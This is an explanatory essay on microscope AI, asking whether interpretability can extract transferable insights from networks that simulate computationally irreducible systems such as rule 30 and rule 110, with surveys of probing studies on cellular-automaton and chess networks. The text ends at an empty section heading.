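# What interpretability can extract from a model that simulates rather than abstracts

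## Microscope AI, simulation and abstraction

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of machine learning without letting the machine act. Developers train a neural network to predict a body of data. People then use interpretability, the study of what a trained network represents and computes internally, to find out what the network learned, and they use those findings in their own decisions. The proposal assumes that a network that predicts well must contain something people could learn.

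That assumption may be false for some networks. A network could predict a system by exploiting a regularity, as ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from an eighteen-year cycle. It could also simulate the system step by step and output the end state. Its predictions might then be perfect, but someone who inspected the network might find only the original system in a less convenient form.

### The proposal as first stated

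Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, coined the term "microscope AI", but most readers learned of the proposal from Evan Hubinger's 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) Hubinger presented the post as his interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led the interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah replied that it was pretty accurate, and gave much of the credit for the idea of microscope AI to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

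Olah complained that people who worry about AI had accepted too quickly that advanced AI would consist of agents, meaning systems that take actions in the world. Many of them thought agents were dangerous. Olah agreed that agents would probably be more competitive, but thought nothing forced anyone to build them. A developer could instead train a predictive model on a lot of data, use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned, and let those insights guide people's actions. Either a person or an automated process could apply the insights to decisions.

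Olah's example was Google Translate. People ordinarily use it as a tool: they type in a sentence and get a translation, but learn little about how the two languages correspond. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that the translation network had implicitly acquired. A linguist might find a pattern of word order there that no grammar book records, and could then use it without the network.

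In an earlier essay, which Hubinger quotes, Olah compared pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope. The viewer learns a little about the telescope but, more remarkably, learns about the stars. Olah concluded that understanding a model must imply understanding the data it works on. This is plausible for a network that has found a regularity. It is much less clear for a network that runs a copy of its subject, because a person could understand exactly how the copying works and still find the subject as puzzling as before.

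Olah also expected a full account of a network to be possible in principle. He pictured a kind of reverse compilation that turns the network into code people can read. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and still be faithful to the network. But it might not be useful at that length, because someone who can run a correct program with millions of lines may still have no idea what it will do next.

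### Ways of looking inside a network

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets its weights, the numbers it uses to multiply and add, which then stay the same for every input. For each input, the network uses the weights to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, layer by layer, and the last layer gives the output. Interpretability researchers have several ways of studying both weights and activations.

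A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If the network predicts the weather, for example, researchers might record its activations on thousands of inputs, note the air pressure over Paris for each, and train the probe to recover the pressure from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry that information in an accessible form. This doesn't show that the network uses the information, and a probe can find only what someone thought to look for.

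Sparse autoencoders remove part of that second limitation. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little by examining them one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of features, each a direction in the space of activations, and rewrites every set of activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it. They don't have to choose the features beforehand, but they still have to interpret them, and the rewritten activations only approximate the originals.

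Circuit analysis follows the weights that connect one feature to the next to learn how a network computes, not only what it represents. In Hubinger's example from image recognition, networks detect a dog facing either way by building one detector for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right, then combining the two. A person can check this small piece of an algorithm.

Researchers use probes, dictionaries and circuits to form hypotheses about what a network is doing. They test these hypotheses by overwriting some of the activations partway through a computation, often with activations from a different input, and seeing how the output changes. If a group of activations represents the pressure over Paris and the network relies on it, overwriting those activations with values for a higher pressure should change the forecast as a higher pressure would.

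### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without a known one

The difference between exploiting a regularity and running a copy is easier to study in elementary cellular automata than in weather, because the automata are far simpler and nobody can write down everything that drives weather. Each automaton is a row of black or white cells that changes in steps. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements of black and white, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

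The rules have standard numbers, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram made popular. As Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, explain, one writes black as 1 and white as 0, lists the eight new colours in a fixed order, and reads the list as a binary number. Here are two of the 256:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
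|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New colour, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row of the table is a complete rule for turning a system's state at one moment into its state at the next. There are no hidden causes or noise. If one of the two systems is harder to predict than the other, the difficulty must come from how its steps build on each other.

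Rule 90 has a compact description, in which each new cell is its left neighbour XOR its right neighbour. XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Take five neighbouring cells a, b, c, d, e. After one step, the cell in b's place holds a XOR c, and the cell in d's place holds c XOR e. After a second step, the middle cell holds (a XOR c) XOR (c XOR e). Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so the two c's cancel, leaving a XOR e. Two steps of rule 90 therefore equal one step of the same rule with neighbours two places away. Applying this two-step rule twice produces the same cancellation, so four steps equal one step with neighbours four places away, and the pattern continues with each further doubling.

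So after 2ᵏ steps, a cell is the XOR of the two starting cells 2ᵏ places to its left and right. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, computing any cell at step 1,024 takes two lookups and one XOR.

Other numbers of steps take a little more computation. A thousand steps break up into jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8, and each jump doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the answer is the XOR of 64 starting cells. The method works for every rule that only XORs cells together. *Optimal Constrained Resource Allocation Strategies under Low Risk Circumstances*, a 2009 paper on games and allocation problems, gives a running time of order n log m for finding a whole row of n cells after m steps, compared with n times m for going step by step.

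The shortcut also shows in the patterns. *Cellular automata and self-organized criticality* describes how rules of this XOR type copy any starting pattern, and how after 2ᵏ steps the copies are 2ᵏ cells from the original. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Nersissian, 2026) proves that, starting from a single black cell, the cell x places from the centre after t steps is black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient "t choose (t + x)/2" is odd. In row 1,024 of Pascal's triangle only the first and last entries are odd, so at step 1,024 the automaton has two black cells, 1,024 places either side of the centre, as the shortcut predicts.

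Rule 30 differs from rule 90 in only two columns of the table. Its new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The direct way to find a cell at step t is to compute every cell it depends on. A cell at step 3 depends on three cells at step 2, and those depend on five at step 1, which makes 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 updates including the cell itself. In general the count is t², which is 1,048,576 for step 1,024. This method works for any cellular automaton, and Moore points out in *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata* that it takes only t rounds with enough processors running in parallel. The total work stays on the order of t².

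The trick that shortens rule 90 fails for rule 30 because nothing cancels. Natal and Al-saadi combined rule 30 with itself and got a two-step rule on five cells, numbered 535,945,230. Each further step makes the table of cases four times longer. Such tables still let a computer skip several steps at a time, and they prove that this cuts the work for row n from the order of n² to the order of n²/log n, a small reduction. Their table for 27 steps at once would fill 4.5 petabytes, and they estimate that it would take about 60 years to overtake a well-optimised ordinary program.

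One term in the algebra accounts for the difference. With colours as numbers and arithmetic modulo 2, rule 30 is left + centre + right + (centre × right). Without the product, it would be rule 150, which also has a shortcut. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* gives a formula for the column next to the centre of rule 150's pattern, in which the nth cell is black if n written in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. The work of using the formula grows only with the number of digits in n.

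Nersissian measured the effect of the extra product by writing rule 30's diagonals (the lines of cells parallel to the right-hand edge of its pattern) as sums of binomial terms. Each non-empty diagonal of rule 90 needs one term. In rule 30, diagonal 20 needs 105 terms, diagonal 28 needs 499, and diagonal 44 needs 64,939. Nersissian adds that these counts do not rule out a fast method for computing a single cell, since another description might be far shorter.

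Nobody knows whether there is a shortcut for computing rule 30's centre column. In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether finding its nth cell always takes at least on the order of n operations. He suspects that it does, but notes that it is hard to prove that any particular computation has no faster method. *Rule 30*, a page by the private research project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, still listed all three questions as open in October 2026.

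### Simulating, abstracting and transferable insight

Simulating a system means predicting it by applying its update rule step by step, through each intermediate state. Here the word does not refer to a language model playing a character. Abstracting means predicting from a smaller description that leaves out most of the state. A shortcut is any method that gets the outcome with much less computation than simulating every step. The rule 90 shortcut for step 1,024 abstracts, because it uses only two of the 2,049 starting cells within reach of the target and skips every row in between.

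Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible when no shortcut can find its outcome. This definition is informal, and formal ones differ. Among cellular automata, rule 90 is reducible, and rule 30 is the standard example of a system believed to be irreducible. In physics, a formula gives the motion of two bodies under gravity, but attempts to find one for three bodies have failed, and Wolfram suspects that the three-body problem is irreducible. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he observes that an AI able to run a cellular automaton's rule could predict everything the automaton does, but only with a great deal of computation. For him, the real issue is whether the AI could make those predictions without doing all that computation.

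A user of microscope AI hopes to extract a transferable insight, meaning a short statement that lets a reader predict, explain or control new cases with far less computation than running the model. The rule 90 shortcut is such an insight. It fits in one sentence and holds for every starting row. It explains why a cell at step 1,024 is black (exactly one of two particular starting cells was black) and shows which cells to change to get the other colour.

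Rule 30's update rule is just as short, but it doesn't qualify as a way of predicting, because a reader who extracts it from a model that works by applying it still has to compute the same 1,048,576 updates as the model. The rule does allow some control. The left neighbour enters rule 30 through a plain XOR, so reversing the starting cell 1,024 places to the left of a target always reverses the target at step 1,024. A reader can know this without being able to predict the target's colour with or without the change.

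Two networks could both predict rule 90 perfectly 1,024 steps ahead, one by XORing two of its inputs and the other by applying the update rule 1,024 times. Their outputs would be identical, so no accuracy test could tell them apart. A researcher who examined the inside of the first network would find the shortcut. Inside the second, the researcher would find the update rule and 1,023 intermediate rows, and would still have to work out by hand the cancellation that makes the shortcut possible. If a network applied rule 30 step by step, the researcher would not even know whether a shortcut existed.

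## The argument that a simulator holds no insight to extract

Suppose a mathematician proved that rule 30 has no shortcut. Nobody could then find one inside a network that predicts rule 30, however good the tools for looking. This thought generalises into an argument against microscope AI:

1. The domain, meaning the system that the model predicts, is computationally irreducible.
2. A model that predicts the domain accurately must therefore do about as much computation as the domain does.
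3. A transferable insight would let a reader predict new cases with far less computation.
4. Such an insight would be a shortcut, and an irreducible domain has no shortcuts.

So the model holds no transferable insight for anyone to extract.

The irreducibility premise comes from Wolfram, who wrote in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that nobody can predict an irreducible system "except by going through almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself. *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) applies this to AI. It argues that a system computes its behaviour, and anyone predicting that behaviour has to do a computation too. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, a broad conjecture, holds that the predictor's computation can be at most as sophisticated as the system's, so neither people nor AIs can systematically jump ahead of the system.

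Steps 3 and 4 are a reconstruction that applies Wolfram's premise to interpretability. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) come close to these steps in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness were irreducible, nobody could "understand" consciousness, because understanding a phenomenon means being able to predict its final state from its initial conditions, or at least to anticipate intuitively what will happen.

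That is a narrow idea of understanding. Understanding something can also mean being able to explain or control it, and the four steps don't address either ability. Even if the argument is only about prediction, it depends heavily on what "irreducible" means.

### A formal definition

"Almost as many steps" is too vague for a proof, so Zwirn and Delahaye look for a more precise definition. They think it is too strict to call a system irreducible only if every way of reaching its nth state passes through all the earlier ones. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last. It would avoid all the true intermediate states, but nobody would call it a shortcut. They also think it is not enough to require that no program finds the nth state faster than the system itself does, because this leaves out part of the intuition, that any predictor has to follow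 roughly the same path as the system.

Their final definition uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A system is irreducible if every program that can output its state after n steps, for every n, first writes down one intermediate result for each step of the system, and a fixed second program can translate each of these results into the system's true state at that step. The translation has to take much less time than an average step of the simulation. A predictor may therefore encode the system's states in its own way, but only if the encoding is easy to translate at every step.

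From this they prove that no program can beat the most efficient step-by-step simulation of an irreducible system by more than a constant factor. Any program that predicts the system can be modified to pause whenever it writes an intermediate result, run the translator, write out the true state, and then continue. The modified program is a step-by-step simulation, so it can't be faster than the best one. The translations add negligible time, so the original program can't be significantly faster either.

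The phrase "for every n" is essential because, as Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program for any one value of n is one that prints the answer. A trained network usually has a limited range of inputs and a limited horizon, so a theorem about all n doesn't strictly apply to it.

It is also hard to show that a particular system meets the definition. Some automata clearly don't. Starting from one black cell, rule 158 produces rows with a simple repeating structure, so writing down row n takes about n operations, whereas simulation takes about n². No such method is known for rules 30 and 110, but Zwirn and Delahaye list both only as candidates, alongside the sequence of prime numbers and the factorials. Twelve years later, *Explaining Emergence* (2023), which uses essentially the same definition, still described the case of rule 110 as unproven.

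Other definitions of irreducibility use different thresholds. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) requires that for almost all starting states, every prediction method takes time at least proportional to the number of steps. Wolfram's third prize question applies the same linear standard to one starting state, a single black cell. Simulating rule 30 for n steps takes about n² updates, so a method that took n^1.5 operations would save a factor of a thousand at step 1,000,000, yet rule 30 could still count as irreducible by the linear standard. Wolfram calls the choice of standard somewhat arbitrary and doesn't doubt that some saving on n² is possible.

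Whether the second step of the argument follows from the first therefore depends on the definition of irreducibility. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, a general predictor of an irreducible system needs about as much computation as a simulation, but under the linear standard it could need much less, and there could be a large saving to extract.

### Rule 110 and P-completeness

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input, has a more developed version of the premise. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer, doing one operation at a time, can solve in a number of operations that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Predicting t steps of an elementary automaton is in P if a larger t counts as a larger input, because running the automaton takes about t² updates.

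The class NC contains the problems in P that can be solved very quickly when many processors share the work. The number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the input's size, but the time may grow only as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Predicting rule 90 is in NC. Once the shortcut has picked out the starting cells that matter, processors can XOR them in pairs, then XOR the results in pairs, and so on, so 64 cells take six rounds.

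A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. A very fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give very fast parallel methods for all of P, and P would equal NC. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, which would mean that P-complete problems require long sequences of steps that no feasible number of processors can shorten that much.

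One can prove that predicting an automaton is P-complete by showing how to build any logic circuit into its starting pattern, so that the automaton computes the circuit's output as it runs. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does this for two rules in which neighbouring cells vote. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* does it for lattice gases, in which particles move and collide on a grid, so the result extends beyond abstract puzzles.

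In rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that this simple rule is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. In his proof, the row encodes a Turing machine and its tape in a central pattern, with a different repeating pattern on each side. Cook (2009) recounts in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that people first assumed this emulation needed exponentially many steps, which would have made it too inefficient to be a useful translation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then showed that polynomially many steps are enough.

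Predicting rule 110 is therefore P-complete. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that, unless P equals NC, no polynomial amount of parallel hardware can predict t steps of rule 110 in time that grows as a power of log t.

This is good evidence that rule 110 has no shortcut like rule 90's, but it is weaker than irreducibility in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense. It assumes that P and NC differ. It also rules out only drastic parallel speed-ups, so there could still be a parallel method that needs √t rounds, or a serial one that needs t^1.5 operations. Finally, it concerns the hardest starting rows, which Cook's construction has to assemble carefully.

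People often drop these qualifications. For example, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, infers from the universality of rule 110 that computing a cell at row N requires simulating each step in sequence, which is a stronger claim than anyone has proved.

### How secure the premise is

One part of the premise is an unconditional theorem. Wolfram argues that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system, because the universal system could emulate the faster system, which would then have to outrun itself. Zwirn and Delahaye show that no method can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n. They rely on the time hierarchy theorem, under which a machine can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in n² steps. A universal machine emulates other machines with only a logarithmic slowdown, so a larger speed-up would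 solve some of these problems faster than the theorem allows.

A weaker limit of this kind should carry over to rule 110, since it emulates Turing machines with a polynomial slowdown. But these limits guarantee only that some starting states are hard. As Wolfram acknowledges, universality means that suitable starting states exist, and doesn't establish anything about a particular one.

The evidence for irreducibility is weaker for rule 30 than for rule 110. Nobody has shown that rule 30 is universal. The proof for rule 110 assembles moving structures that are easy to see in its patterns, and rule 30 has no obvious equivalents. The case for rule 30's irreducibility is mostly that people have failed to find a shortcut. Wolfram tried statistical tests, searches through simple programs and neural networks on the centre column, and found none.

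The premise is a further conjecture when applied to nature at large. On the website of *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram says he strongly suspects that systems that look complex but are reducible are very rare, though he knows of one class of them.

Failed searches for a faster method may be weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram concedes elsewhere on Wolfram Science that people normally can't tell whether a known method is the most efficient one, and that new algorithms have several times made computations far faster than anyone had thought possible. There were more examples in October 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists among OpenAI's results that month a way to multiply integers in fewer than n log n operations, which many had taken to be the limit. Later that month, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries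 in mathematics, computer science and physics*). Many other hardness results relied on that hypothesis, which says roughly that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case.

There has also been progress in the other direction. In 2019 Wolfram wrote that almost all known lower bounds on the difficulty of specific computations were weak. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP≠VNP, and OpenAI released one later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the result means the permanent of a matrix has no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications, while the determinant, a similar quantity, does. Fortnow's October list has no entry on P versus NC. A proof that rule 30 is irreducible no longer seems out of reach, but neither does finding a shortcut, so anyone who assumes irreducibility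 today is relying on an expectation.

### Exact, approximate and partial prediction

Even if rule 30 is irreducible, the argument rules out only a method that predicts the exact state from any starting state, any number of steps ahead, and people often want less than that.

Someone may want to know only certain cells. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives a formula for the cells seven places in from the right-hand edge of the pattern that grows from a single black cell. The formula takes three short tests on binary numbers, and the colours repeat every 32 steps. One trillion is a multiple of 32, so the cell in that position at step one trillion has the same colour as at step 0, which is white. No simulation could get that far in reasonable time. The same approach doesn't solve the centre column, which crosses onto a new diagonal at every step,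 and Nersissian proves that the periods grow without limit as the diagonals get deeper.

Or they may want to know something about the whole future without knowing any particular state. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proves that if a starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column settles permanently on one colour. If all the black cells lie within w places of the centre, the centre column can hold its first colour for at most w + 2 rows. A reader who sees a starting row 2,001 cells wide can therefore say at once that the centre cell will have changed colour by the 1,003rd row. Rule 90 has no such law. If its starting row has just two black cells, one on each side of the centre, the centre stays white for ever.

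Condrey's theorem does not answer Wolfram's prize questions, but it is short and predicts new cases with almost no computation. It is therefore a transferable insight about a system that may well be irreducible, so the conclusion of the four-step argument is too strong if taken literally.

Approximate prediction can also avoid the need for simulation, but its value depends on what one approximates. In the first billion cells of rule 30's centre column, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. Someone who predicts that about half of the next million will be black will very probably be right without computing any of them, but will have no better than even odds of predicting any single cell.

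A trained network can fall between these extremes. Wolfram trained one with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then asked it to continue patterns 64 cells wide. It got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only vaguely right, and its errors grew once a prediction was slightly wrong. This isn't evidence of a shortcut to exact states, but the network must have learned some regularities to do as well as it did, and those might be worth extracting.

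The hardness proof for rule 110 is a worst-case result. It needs engineered rows, and a model of a natural system may never have to simulate their equivalent. Rule 110 also has predictable large-scale aspects, "however trivial", as *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* puts it. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work in which irreducibility seems to depend on how one represents the problem.

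### HashLife and work done in advance

Step 2 of the argument, that an accurate model must do about as much computation as its domain, has a separate weakness because a predictor can compute results beforehand and store them. The best-known example is HashLife, an algorithm for the Game of Life that Bill Gosper published in 1984.

Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Life is universal, like rule 110. The straightforward way to run it is to update every cell at every step.

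HashLife instead divides the grid into square blocks, each made of four smaller ones, and stores each distinct block only once. With each block it stores as much of the block's future as the block alone determines. Influence in Life travels at most one cell per step, so a block 1,024 cells wide determines what its central square, 512 cells wide, will contain 256 steps later. HashLife computes this the first time the block occurs. When the same block occurs again, anywhere on the grid and at any later time, the program looks up the result instead of simulating the 256 steps.

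The program builds large answers from smaller ones. For a block 1,024 cells wide, it takes nine overlapping blocks of half the width and computes what the centre of each will be after 128 steps. It joins these nine centres into four overlapping blocks and computes their centres after another 128 steps. Those four centres together form the centre of the original block after 256 steps. The recursion ends at blocks of four cells by four, where the program applies Life's rule directly. There are only 65,536 possible blocks of that size.

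Each time a block's width doubles, HashLife can skip twice as many steps. It can cover billions of steps very quickly when simulating a "gun", a pattern that fires off identical moving shapes at regular intervals. In a disorderly pattern, large blocks hardly ever recur, and the bookkeeping can make HashLife slower than plain simulation. Wolfram makes the general point that looking up large blocks helps only if some of them are common enough, much as in data compression.

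A neural network could do something similar. Training involves an enormous amount of computation, and the weights could store some of the results, so that the network later answers familiar questions with far less computation than the domain itself uses. This is consistent with irreducibility, because the computation was done earlier and the stored results cover only cases similar to those seen in training. So we can't infer that a model is simulating a domain just because the domain is irreducible and the model is accurate.

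Gosper's own gun illustrates the difference between such a store and an insight. The gun repeats every 30 steps, and a person who knows this short, transferable fact can work out what the gun will look like at step one billion with a single division. HashLife's table for the same gun is a long list of blocks and their futures, and someone could read all of it without noticing the number 30. The table would also be no help with a new pattern made of new blocks. It still has some value, because a block that keeps recurring in it marks a place where the system repeats itself, and a researcher could start looking there.

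Nersissian makes a related distinction for rule 30. Evaluating a known formula for a diagonal takes little computation, but the fact that a formula exists doesn't limit how much work it takes to find. If a network's training had done that work, reading the formula out of the network could save a researcher a great deal of work, even though the formula covers only one diagonal.

### The version that survives

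The argument's second step is unnecessary. If no general shortcut to a system's exact outcomes exists, nobody can read one out of a model of that system, even with better interpretability tools. This is true whether the model simulates, looks up stored answers or does something else.

This version of the argument is sound, but it applies only where the domain is irreducible. Finding that a model simulates doesn't establish irreducibility, since a network can run even a reducible system such as rule 90 step by step.

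The argument also doesn't rule out extracting several things, including the update rule. The model may use millions of multiplications for a step that takes one lookup in an eight-entry table, so a person who recovers the table can predict the system with far less computation than running the model requires, even if the number of steps stays the same. If nobody knew the system's rule, recovering it would also be a scientific discovery.

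Interpretability could also extract the simulated state. Irreducibility helps here, at least in theory, because by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, every general and exact predictor of an irreducible system must produce intermediate results that are easy to translate into the system's true states. Their theorem doesn't cover a network with a fixed number of layers, but it gives researchers a reason to look for the states.

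Regularities like Condrey's deadline also remain possible, as do large-scale patterns that hold even when the details are unpredictable. Irreducibility limits how much computation anyone can save when predicting an outcome, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation afterwards. A simulation might take a million updates to reach a black cell, and that outcome could still depend on only a handful of starting cells.

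## Whether trained networks simulate the systems they predict

If a system's behavior can only be predicted exactly by computing every step, a network that does so must carry out that computation during training or when it runs. But real networks are rarely exact, and many have too few layers to compute every step, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given network simulates the system. This matters for interpretability because a simulator holds intermediate states that people might read, while a network that predicts in some other way may hold none.

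### Depth and sequential steps

Most networks have a fixed number of layers that run one after another, though the operations within a layer can run at the same time. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 15 layers therefore does about 15 rounds of computation, however hard the input. It would have to cover dozens of steps in each layer to predict an automaton 1,000 steps ahead in one pass.

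A layer could compute several steps at once with a merged lookup table, like the ones Natal and Al-saadi built for rule 30. For k steps of an elementary cellular automaton, the table needs 2^(2k+1) entries, or 8 for one step, 2,048 for five, 2,097,152 for ten and about 2.2 trillion for twenty. A network doesn't have to store the table itself, and for rule 90 it could use the short XOR formula. But if a rule has no such formula, the network can reduce its depth only by becoming enormously wide.

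Small systems don't have this problem. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) studies finite-state automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of states. Each symbol corresponds to a table that lists the next state for each current state. Two such tables combine into one of the same size, so a network can combine the tables for neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and process 1,024 symbols in ten rounds. The paper proves that shallow transformers can represent a solution of this kind for every finite-state automaton. The transformers trained in the study did learn shortcuts, but these were brittle on unfamiliar inputs. The method is impractical for a row of 64 cells, because each table would need 2⁶⁴ entries, one for each possible state of the row.

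*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* bases a general claim about machine learning on the limits of depth. It builds on proofs that transformers and several other common architectures can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if their depth and numerical precision are fixed and their width grows polynomially with the input. TC⁰ lies inside NC, the class of problems that many processors working together can solve very quickly. Since predicting rule 110 is P-complete, no such network can predict it in one pass for every starting row and every number of steps, unless P equals NC. The paper also proves that a diffusion model stays within TC⁰ if the network inside it does, even though the model refines a noisy output over many rounds.

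Running the same layers repeatedly is also enough, and so is letting the network write out intermediate results and read them back in, as language models do when they reason in words before answering. Both add sequential steps without adding layers. The paper says that its limits, like the hardness proof for rule 110, apply only to exact answers in the worst case.

### Networks trained on cellular automata

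A network that can represent a computation may still fail to learn it. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) recounts an earlier finding by Springer and Kenyon that standard convolutional networks could not reliably learn even one step of the Game of Life unless they were much wider than the smallest network that can represent the rule. The paper's remedy is a different activation function, the nonlinear operation each unit applies.

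Wolfram's 2024 network got the simple parts of an automaton's pattern right but the complicated parts only vaguely right. It had 59 layers, which in principle is enough for dozens of sequential steps. Its error fell in sudden jumps during training, which Wolfram thinks may have been "discoveries". But the network did not learn to apply the rule correctly step after step, because then it would have got the complicated parts right too.

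Other experiments varied how many steps ahead the network had to predict. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) gave a four-layer transformer the first ten rows of a pattern 20 cells wide and had it predict a later row. Each cell depended on five cells in the row above, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. The tests used only rules that had not appeared in training, so the transformer had to infer the rule as well as apply it. It got 96% of the cells right when predicting the next row, 80% when it had to skip one row, and less than 75% when it had to skip two or three.

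When Burtsev supplied the rule, accuracy was almost perfect with up to one row skipped but fell to about 75% again when more were skipped, so inferring the rule was not the main difficulty. Depth made more difference. Transformers that learned to output four future rows at once needed two layers to predict the first row accurately, at least four for the second, seven for the third and ten for the fourth. We would expect roughly this pattern if the layers apply the rule one step after another.

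*Beyond Memorization* (2025) used the same kind of task but counted a prediction as correct only if the whole row was right. A four-layer transformer scored 0.95 when predicting one step ahead, 0.40 for two steps, and below 0.25 for three and four. Widening it barely helped. Three-step prediction kept improving up to about 12 layers, but four-step prediction was still poor with 16, so adding layers doesn't guarantee that the trained network will make use of them.

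The same study tested several ways of adding sequential computation to the four-layer network. Letting the network choose how often to repeat its layers extended its predictions by about one step. It reached three steps with reinforcement learning that let it write intermediate text first but rewarded only the final row. A network that learned to write out each intermediate row scored above 90% for up to four steps. Because that network's output includes the intermediate rows, researchers don't have to search its activations for a simulation.

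The two studies differ on whether learning to output the rule helps a network predict further ahead. In Burtsev's experiment, a transformer that also had to output the rule got about 85% of cells right with two or three rows skipped, compared with about 75% for one that had to output the intermediate rows. *Beyond Memorization* found no such benefit at longer horizons.

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, tested whether repeated passes through a model's layers help it compute rule 110. Their four-layer model read four unrelated rows of 24 cells and later had to predict the first cell of each row after 32 steps. It lost direct access to each row before it had to answer, so it had to do the computation while reading. With one pass, it gave fully correct answers only about 10% of the time, which was close to guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20%,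 and three or four to above 30%. Four passes make 16 layers for 32 steps, so even with four passes the model would have had to cover two steps per layer on average. Lee and colleagues add that their results hold for a fixed amount of training, and that a model without loops might do better with more.

Even a network that predicts the next row perfectly may not contain the rule as a table. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) tests two-layer transformers on unseen rules, using input rows in which every possible neighbourhood has already occurred. A network can then find an earlier place with the same neighbourhood and copy the cell that came below it. Researchers call a part of a transformer that matches and copies in this way an induction head. A researcher looking inside such a network would find a general copying method instead of the eight or 32 entries of a particular rule.

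### Look-ahead in a chess network

The automaton experiments mostly measure outputs, but in chess, researchers have looked for the intermediate steps. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that normally searches through many lines of play, but its policy network can pick a move in one pass without search. The network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can read or overwrite the activations for one square at a time.

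*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a chess network using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle's best line had at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy from the network's activations in the starting position.

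Jenner and colleagues then overwrote the activations on single squares with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10 on the third move's target square reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Overwriting the most influential unrelated square would have taken it down only to about 37%. They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting one number in it, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, sharply lowered the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

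So the network uses information about future moves, but it is less clear that it plays the game forward internally. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the effect out to the seventh move and found that the network evaluates more than one line of play. But the opponent's moves had no significant direct effect when they landed on squares not shared with other moves, although probes could detect them. A step-by-step simulation would have to go through the position after each reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles, which would leave little for an intervention to disturb.

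The network also seems to process its candidate moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computation of another Leela network into features and traced which ones drove each move. The most influential features for the top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network rated one much higher than the other.

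### Plans in Sokoban-playing networks

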